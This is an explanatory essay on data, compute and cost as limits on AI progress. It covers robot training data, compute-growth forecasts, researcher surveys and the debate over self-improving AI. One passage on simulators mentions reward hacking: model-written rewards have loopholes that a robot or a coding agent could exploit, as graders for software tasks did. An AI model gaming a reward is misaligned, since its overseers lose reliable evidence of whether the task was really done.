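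Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Around 2016, Google had a room of robot arms that tried to pick up objects all day and scored their own results. Construction Physics predicts that robots at work will eventually become the largest source of data, and the company Physical Intelligence is already testing this approach in a chocolate factory. But few robots do such work so far, and factory work repeats the same movements under nearly the same conditions, so each extra hour teaches the model little. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, calls it a "chicken-and-egg problem", since a robot has to be useful before anyone will give it work to learn from.

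### The stock of robot data and the stock of text

Construction Physics cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist, a thousand times what GPT-3 trained on. To compare text with robot data, Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, converts tokens into reading time, at 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens a word. That is 23,400 tokens an hour, so 300 trillion tokens would take about 12.8 billion hours to read. Set against that, the robot collections are very small:

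| Collection | Hours | How many times larger the stock of text is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABC-130K, the largest open set of robot demonstrations | 3,500 | 3.7 million |
| Recordings behind Physical Intelligence's π0 model | over 10,000 | up to 1.3 million |
| Scale AI's collection in one year | over 100,000 | up to 130,000 |
| Nvidia's human recordings, including the unreleased part | 1 million | 13,000 |

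The ABC-130K figure comes from Understanding AI, and the π0 figure comes from *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025). The ratios are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because an hour of reading and an hour of towel folding are not really equivalent.

No one knows how many hours of recorded data robots need. Arian Sadeghi of Micro1, which sells such data, says "probably billions". At 160,000 hours a month, Micro1 would take about 520 years to supply one billion. At the Chinese prices, one billion hours would cost $85 billion to $115 billion, while investors put a little over $6 billion into humanoid robots in 2025. If Sadeghi is right, recording alone can't supply enough data at today's prices.

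He may well be wrong, because hours are a poor measure of how useful data is. A model can learn less from ten thousand hours of handling towels in one factory than from ten thousand hours in different homes. Another study of human video that varunnair191587 discusses found that recordings from more places helped a model work in new places, and recordings of more people helped it copy new people.

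### More recordings or better simulators

Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed doubt that simulation is enough and want more real data, though they disagree about which kind. The essay *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* argues that almost every hour of remote operation comes from similar robots in similar rooms. It proposes training robots first on varied first-person video, then refining their skills with precise sensors and reinforcement learning.

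In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), the roboticist Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow language models, which first learned by imitation and then improved through reinforcement learning. He accepts that robotics is "science rich and data poor" and still needs recordings for the imitation stage. But he thinks that imitation will leave robots unreliable, and that people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. He proposes building a simulator of each real scene, practising there and then returning to the real robot.

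The order he proposes is well supported. The 25 hammer demonstrations cut training time by nearly 90%, and AlphaStar made no progress without imitation first. Vedder adds that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on both first-person human video and remote operation, and he credits that training for the model's ability to control robots on basic tasks it had not practised. It is much less certain that the second stage will work for household chores. A copy of a real kitchen has the right cupboards in the right places, which helps with variety, but it doesn't reproduce the friction of a wet plate. Sony solved that problem for a ball and a racket by measuring thousands of fast shots, and someone would have to do the same for cloth, food and liquids.

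IEEE Spectrum's article "Agentic Robotics" covers another possibility, in which coding agents write the simulators and the rewards. This would save a lot of work, because rewards for intermediate steps are hard to write and don't carry over from one task to another, such as from hammering to pouring. According to the Stanford notes, training speed also often depends on the code around the physics, which resets the scene and calculates the reward. Language models write this kind of code well. But a reward written by a model can have loopholes, as the graders for software tasks did, and a simulator's imperfect physics adds more for the robot to exploit. A coding agent also can't work out how slippery a plate is without a measurement from a real one.

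## Forecasts and budgets: predictions that rested on one of these limits

Forecasters have often tried to predict AI progress by choosing one input, measuring its growth and estimating when there will be enough of it. They usually chose compute because it is the easiest to count. Go was an early test case, and many of the predictions are now old enough to check.

### How much of AlphaGo was hardware

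The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol began in March 2016, the policy researcher Miles Brundage asked in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* whether the program was as far ahead of its time as people were saying. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. Brundage thought the smallest version, which ran on 48 CPUs and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. The largest ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 Elo to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level.

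Brundage argued that a fair comparison of AlphaGo with earlier programs has to adjust for hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo used far more hardware than any earlier Go program he knew of, learned from a large collection of human games, and had 15 to 20 people working on it, compared with one or two on Facebook's rival program. He concluded that the jump was smaller than it looked, though still impressive. He couldn't say how much smaller, because nobody had run the older programs on a comparable cluster.

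Brundage also projected AlphaGo's strength for the match against Lee. DeepMind's hardware tests gave AlphaGo two seconds per move, and he extended the trend to about five minutes, 150 times as long. That gave roughly 3,500 Elo, about Lee's level. AlphaGo won 4–1, but DeepMind had also spent the months before the match improving the program, so the result can't show whether hardware alone would have been enough. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) concluded more generally from Brundage's graph that exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in Elo. Jones later measured the same pattern in Hex.

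Hardware was a poor predictor of AlphaGo's later strength. Within a year of the win over Lee Sedol, AlphaGo Master was rated over 1,100 Elo higher than the version that beat him, and it played on 4 TPUs instead of 48.

Brundage was right that AlphaGo's victory should have surprised people less. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, had thought it was a decade away. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Progress then slowed, so he would probably have given a later date if he had repeated the forecast in 2015.

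### Ten times more compute every year

OpenAI's 2018 article "AI and Compute", now headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, estimated how much compute well-known AI systems had used in training. AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in photographs, had trained for less than a week on two GPUs. AlphaGo Zero had used the most compute, about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. Between the two, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold per year. At the pre-2012 rate of doubling about every two years, it would have grown sixfold over the same period.

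OpenAI thought the growth in compute could continue for several more years if developers had enough economic incentive, though it warned that no one could tell from past growth how long the trend would last. The hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually stop the trend.

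Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) calculated when the growth in compute for the largest AI runs would become unaffordable. Because the price of compute was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including earlier experiments. He took $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, as the most a company could spend on one experiment. Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, or about 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend 1% of US output, as on the Manhattan Project at its peak, could sustain the trend for five or six years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing hardware.

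Carey was right that the trend had to break. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs. If training compute had kept growing at the rate OpenAI measured, the largest run of early 2025 would have used about 10^31 FLOPs. On H100s at November 2026 prices, with the 33% utilisation that OpenAI usually assumed, that run would cost about $33 trillion, roughly the annual GDP of the United States. The largest runs actually used somewhat more than 10^26 FLOPs, which would cost more than $330 million at the same prices and utilisation.

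Carey also expected the trend to reach the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years before it ended. This is about 6 × 10^26 FLOPs, based on a median estimate of 10^18 FLOPs per second for the brain. Carey expected the largest runs to get there by about 2022, but in early 2025 they were still approaching it. The researcher Ben Garfinkel was pessimistic about what the trend implied because it would soon stop. In response, *On AI and Compute* argued that AI systems might have more compute than a brain by then.

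This forecast was weaker than the one about cost. Estimates of the brain's compute differ by a factor of more than 10^11, so they barely narrow down where the milestone falls. Carey also assumed that an AI would learn from as little data as a person. Someone who read 16 hours a day for 18 years would read about 2.5 billion tokens, while language models pretrain on trillions.

Neither OpenAI's chart nor Carey's calculation accounted for the fact that reaching a given level takes less compute over time. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* later estimated that AlphaZero needed an eighth of the compute AlphaGo Zero had used a year earlier to reach the same strength. In Stratego, Ataraxos cost about 1/500 as much to train as DeepNash had three years before. A forecaster who counts only compute will therefore underestimate what a fixed budget can buy.

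### Who can pay for the largest runs

OpenAI was projected to spend around $19 billion on research compute in 2026, which is close to Carey's ceiling for a single experiment but has to cover everything OpenAI tries. If final training runs took the same 9.6% of the budget that Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, they would cost about $1.8 billion. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites guesses that generating data takes around 20% of compute, which would cost about twice as much as the final training runs.

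A company therefore needs roughly ten times the cost of the final run to develop a leading model this way. Only a handful of companies can afford that, though a university can afford to train the world's best Stratego player.

Even for them, money and compute are not quite the same limit. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, and still made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. (The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes.) An operating loss of 3% of revenue suggests that the company still had money but needed more chips than it had reserved, and had to pay a high price for them at short notice.

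In China the shortage of chips is more severe. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Chinese developers could spend more money and still be short of chips.

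### What researchers expected

Another way to forecast is to ask the people who build AI. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. These are the years in which the average reaches 50%:

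| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the last date, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the numbers of respondents. The forecast barely changed in the six years to 2022, then shifted by 18 years in about two years.

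These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, the 50% date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for automating every task, although the two events are nearly the same. In 2023, people who gave a probability for a fixed year put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who gave a year for a fixed probability put it 17 years away.

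Survey results also depend on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Only about 10% of those invited in 2024 replied, and the researchers who ran that survey think it under-represents the leading companies, whose staff now publish less. These two biases could shift the forecasts in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

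Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine that there had been only half as much of each input over the previous decade, and to estimate how much AI progress would have been lost. Respondents thought that halving the fall in compute prices would have reduced progress the most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms the least. But the differences were small, and suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, which may mean that they misunderstood the question.

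### Milestones with little experience

Some milestones in these surveys limit how much experience an agent may have. In one, an AI must beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. In another, it must beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play. Grace and colleagues list the six tasks that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected to take more than ten years. Neither of these milestones is on the list, so the researchers expected both by about 2033.

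Agents that learn from scratch are still some way from reaching the Atari milestone. On the Atari 100k benchmark, whose games are easier than average, agents get almost two hours of play and still score below the human reference in many games. Language models can now figure out unfamiliar puzzle games in tens of actions, but their training data includes a lot about Atari games, so their scores would not show whether the milestone had been met.

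The Go milestone is further away. Carey estimates that AlphaGo Zero passed the version that beat Lee after about 2.5 million games. A professional who played eight one-hour games every day for 30 years would play fewer than 90,000. Developers have had little reason to close this gap, because they need only compute to generate more games.

The researchers made the opposite mistake about mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in a top journal, and 27 to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than three years later, although nobody had formally validated the result as of October.

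The contrast between proofs and the Go and Atari milestones fits the three limits of data, compute and cost. Computers can check a proof, so developers can give a model as many attempts as they can pay for, and they had good reason to pay. The milestones don't allow unlimited attempts. Earlier in the decade, the researchers' forecasts had been accurate overall. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 forecasts with the results about six years later and judged them "just right", although AI still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds well.

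### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
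| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and Todd found that things they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

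Todd attributes his errors partly to uncertainty about a trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or slow down again, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also misread scores that rise by a constant factor. On such a curve, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects a model at 10% to reach 12% next will be far too low.

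Some forecasters were more accurate about the same test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Most of the panel that Todd joined in August 2025 expected less than 32% even a year later than that. The choice of respondents can evidently affect a survey's accuracy more than how recent the survey is.

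Forecasters underestimated AI progress most on tests that a program can grade. But most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. He expected AI companies to earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high.

### Would a shortage of data slow self-improving AI?

Forecasters today disagree most about what happens once AI does most AI research. In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI automates programming and research, and the resulting systems then improve themselves within months. Todd estimates that events have since moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described.

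In July 2026 Transformer published the case that scarce data would hold this process back. Tom Reed, formerly of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI research consists of many skills people learn from experience, such as choosing good experiments, running huge computer clusters and making the chips. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and some of it doesn't exist yet because nobody has run the studies. Reed thinks that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt to use them would fail, and such delays would add several years to the process.

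Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds training tasks for several leading developers. To train a model to resist hidden malicious instructions, he needs experts in attacking models, and the number he can hire is limited. He says growing too fast would "just produce slop".

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought disagrees. He argues that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs, so a much more efficient way of learning must exist. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. He expects automated researchers to find this more efficient method quickly. Davidson adds that data companies will supply whatever developers are willing to pay for. Developers already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, though far less than they spend on compute.

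The teenager is weaker evidence than it seems, because those 20 hours come after about 16 years of seeing, moving and watching other people drive, and an AI would need a substitute for that experience. Recent results give Davidson better support. In nine months of 2026, language models went from below 1% to 81% on hidden puzzle games they had to learn in a single session. But those games have fixed rules and clear goals, and Reed's examples are mostly jobs that have neither.

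Ege Erdil, of the task supplier Mechanize, expects a slower path because, as he has long argued, research needs compute for experiments as well as researchers. If he is right, a million automated researchers would soon be waiting for chips. This is plausible because developers already use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. In a debate in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and his median date for automating all work was 2040.

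The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has moved its forecasts earlier. They centre on the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains a simple way to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. The method assumes that if AI makes programmers u times as fast, u − 1 grows exponentially. The forecast depends heavily on the starting value of u, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo's estimate was 2. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Suppose that u − 1 doubles every six months and that an Automated Coder needs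 u = 10. The wait is then about 10 months starting from 4, 19 months from 2, and 33 months from 1.2.

In November 2026 the project moved its forecast earlier again. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes METR's report that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled as the most influential new evidence in the debate.

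METR's report is also evidence against Erdil's view, because METR ruled out extra compute as the source of the speed-up. But Anthropic has kept the main evidence secret, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones, and METR's own Ajeya Cotra called for far more concrete evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

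The report is a much weaker answer to Reed. METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, the tasks for which developers can most easily make more data. Anthropic's models could have improved twice as fast on them while learning little about how to run a chip factory. The forecasts for 2027 assume that research consists mostly of such tasks.
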